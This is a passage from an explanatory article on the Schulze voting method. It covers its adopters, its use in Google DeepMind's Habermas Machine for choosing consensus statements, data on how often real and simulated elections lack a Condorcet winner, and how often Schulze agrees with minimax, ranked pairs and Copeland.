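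Some organisations use the method for more than choosing one winner. The Pirate Party of Austria, the Communist Party of Austria and a third party, The Change, used it to draw up a joint list for the 2014 European elections. A list must also rank the candidates below the winner, and path victories do not always determine that ranking.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used the method to elect members of its Board of Trustees in 2008, 2009 and 2011. It later moved to a form of score voting, in which voters rate each candidate separately instead of ranking them. According to Schulze, several language editions of Wikipedia use the Schulze method for their own decisions.

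In October 2026 Schulze counted more than 200 organisations using the method, with over four million members. Membership is a poor measure of how many people vote this way. Schulze's list includes the engineering association IEEE, which has about 486,000 members but uses the method to manage conference reviews and elect conference chairs. Dozens of Swedish associations are on the list because they use VoteIT, a decision tool that includes the method, though they may have chosen the software for other reasons.

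### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is a pair of language models that write statements for a group of people who disagree, aiming for wording that the whole group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. The Schulze method comes in at the fourth step:

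1. Each participant, usually one of five, writes a short opinion.
2. One model drafts 16 candidate statements from these opinions.
3. The other model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 statements.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and selects a statement.

The system repeats this process to produce several statements. The participants then rank those statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks the winner again. After the participants criticise the winning statement, the system writes revised versions and they vote again.

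Tessler and colleagues wanted a clone-independent method so that very similar statements would not split the vote. This is a strong reason, because a model that drafts 16 statements from the same five opinions is likely to produce some that are nearly the same, and the system rejected only exact duplicates.

An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *habermas machine*, gives robustness to strategic voting as a second reason for using the Schulze method. This is a better argument for using rankings at all than for preferring the Schulze method to other ranking methods, since a coalition can find a useful false ballot in polynomial time. An earlier version of the system combined estimates of how strongly each person liked a statement, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that such a system may reward people who exaggerate. They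 also report that the simulated election contributed more to the statements' popularity than any other part of the system. That finding doesn't separate the effect of the predictions from that of the counting, so it is not evidence that the Schulze method worked better than another rule would have.

Ties are a particular concern with so few voters. If five people rank 16 statements without ties, the 120 pairs of statements can only have margins of 1, 3 or 5. Many victories must therefore be equally strong, so the proof that the winner is unique does not apply.

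### How often real votes have no Condorcet winner

The Schulze method, ranked pairs, minimax and Copeland's method all elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. The share of elections without a Condorcet winner is therefore an upper limit on how often the choice among these four methods can matter.

Very few large political elections lack a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) examined 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and found a Condorcet winner in all but two. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes the Oakland contest as only the second documented American case without one, after a Minneapolis council race in 2021. Among 1,171 elections, most of them for several seats, *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) found 13 (1.1%) without a Condorcet winner. Surveys provide no robust evidence of a majority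 cycle in any of 253 elections across 59 countries.

The choice between a Condorcet method and instant-runoff voting matters more often. Switching from instant-runoff voting to any of the four methods would have changed the result in at least 52 of the 1,171 elections, because instant-runoff voting would not have elected the Condorcet winner. That is at least four times as many elections as the choice among the four methods could have changed. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that instant-runoff voting almost always elects the Condorcet winner in American elections, so even this difference is rare there.

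Condorcet winners are less common in small polls. The Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website for ranked polls, offers the Schulze method among others. *BallotRank* found a Condorcet winner in 73.6% of 22,309 polls from this site. The polls that had one averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports figures from Andrew Myers, who runs the service, for non-political polls. A Condorcet winner existed in 83% of those with at least ten votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300.

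A poll without a Condorcet winner need not contain a cycle, because two options may tie. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* covers varied data, including sports results and rankings of cities. Of its elections, 86% had a Condorcet winner, 8% had only a weak Condorcet winner, and the remaining 6% must have had a majority cycle. For the city rankings, the figures were 37%, 28% and 35%. These rankings compare cities by many different measures, so there is less reason to expect agreement among them than among voters judging the same politicians.

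Votes in organisations that use the Schulze method are often more like these small polls than a city election. The Pirate Party's vote in Berlin, for example, had only 106 valid ballots and a cycle at the top. The choice of method therefore probably matters more often for these organisations than it does in public elections.

### Why simulated electorates produce more cycles

Many simulations draw each voter's ranking independently, with every possible ranking equally likely. No candidate then has an underlying advantage, so chance decides each contest. With 1,001 voters, a typical margin is about 32 votes. Adding voters increases the typical margin in votes, but chance still decides each contest, so cycles do not disappear.

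Real voters usually have some preferences in common. Suppose each voter has a 52% chance of preferring x to y. With 100 voters, x's expected margin is 4, but chance typically shifts it by about 10, so y often wins. With 10,000 voters, the expected margin is 400 and the typical shift is only about 100, so y almost never wins. In a large electorate, the majorities therefore follow the voters' underlying preferences, and a cycle is likely only if those preferences contain one. This helps explain why larger polls on Myers's site have a Condorcet winner more often. They also have fewer tied pairs.

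Political opinions often prevent such cycles because they line up from left to right. Suppose the candidates stand in a row and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, arrange the voters by the position of their favourite and take the one in the middle. This voter's favourite, m, is the Condorcet winner:

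- Against any candidate to the right of m, the middle voter and everyone further left prefer m, which is a majority.
- Against any candidate to the left of m, the middle voter and everyone further right prefer m, which is also a majority.

Preferences in the 21-voter election cannot be single-peaked. If they were, only the candidates at the two ends of the row could come last on a ballot, but eight voters rank b last, seven rank a last and six rank c last.

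Real voters do not fit the pattern perfectly either, but the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government concludes that they mostly fit it in partisan elections, and that virtually all real elections have a Condorcet winner.

How often simulated elections have a Condorcet winner can depend greatly on the model used to generate the votes. *Map of Elections* (2024) generated 480 elections with 100 candidates each from many different models. Overall, 55% had a Condorcet winner, but only one of the elections with uniformly random rankings did. The website Accurate Democracy reports simulations by Samuel Merrill in which cycles occurred in 47.5% of elections with ten candidates and 25 voters whose opinions were scattered at random. With five candidates and 200 voters, most of them moderates, the figure was below 1%. Merrill's two cases also differ in the numbers of candidates and voters,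 so the spread of opinion accounts for only part of the gap.

### How often the methods agree

Wright (2009), in *Objective Measures of Preferential Ballot Voting Systems*, an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, measured how often pairs of methods elect the same candidate. Each simulated election had 1,001 voters with uniformly random rankings. The second column gives the probability of a Condorcet winner in this model, which Wright took from earlier work by William Gehrlein:

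| Candidates | Condorcet winner exists | Schulze and minimax | Schulze and ranked pairs | Ranked pairs and minimax | Schulze and Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91.2% |
| 4 | 82.5% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 76.7% |
| 6 | 68.5% | 99.1% | 93.0% | 92.3% | 72.6% |
| 7 | 63.1% | 98.9% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 70.3% |

Schulze cites these results to support the claim that the Schulze method agrees with minimax in almost 99% of cases. The two methods agree in 98.9% of cases with seven candidates, and more often with fewer. They also choose the same winner in the 21-voter election, while ranked pairs chooses a different one.

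The low figures for Copeland's method are mostly due to ties, which Wright counts as disagreements. With three or four candidates, these ties occur whenever there is no Condorcet winner, so the last column nearly matches the second. Wright also compared each method's winner with the candidate who had the most victories in the same election. With four candidates, the Schulze winner averaged 99.5% of the maximum number of victories. When there is no Condorcet winner, the maximum is two victories, and a Schulze winner outside the Copeland tie has one, or 50%. The Schulze winner was therefore outside the tie in only about 1% of elections.

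Much of the agreement in the table comes from elections with a Condorcet winner. In Schulze's own simulation, which excluded such elections, the Schulze method, minimax, ranked pairs and River all chose the same winner in 80.9% of elections with four candidates, but in only 45.0% of those with ten.

Wright's figures can be combined with the counts of actual ballots to estimate roughly how often the methods would disagree in real elections. With seven candidates, the Schulze method and ranked pairs disagreed in 10.0% of the simulated elections. All these disagreements were among the 36.9% of elections without a Condorcet winner, so the two methods disagreed in about 27% of that group. If the same share applied to the 1.1% of real elections without a Condorcet winner, the two methods would elect different candidates about once in 330 elections. For the Schulze method and minimax, the same calculation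 gives about once in 3,000. Real cycles may well involve fewer candidates than random ones, which would make disagreements rarer. Disagreements would be much more common in small polls with many options.

Such close agreement can also be an argument for the simpler method. Wright recommends minimax because it usually gives the same result as the Schulze method and is much easier to explain to a sceptical public. In *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, Darlington (2018) also prefers minimax, which performed best in all five of his simulation studies. He finds good reasons to ignore the standard objections to it.

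The main reply is that random rankings rarely contain clones, so these simulations hardly test the property that most clearly separates the two methods. How much this matters depends on where the candidates come from. If no pair ties, clones can change a minimax result only when at least three of them beat one another in a cycle, and a party can't easily make voters rank its candidates that way. Wright's case for minimax is therefore strong for an ordinary election with a few distinct candidates. It is weaker for the Habermas Machine, which can produce many versions of the same statement and has only five rankings to choose between them.
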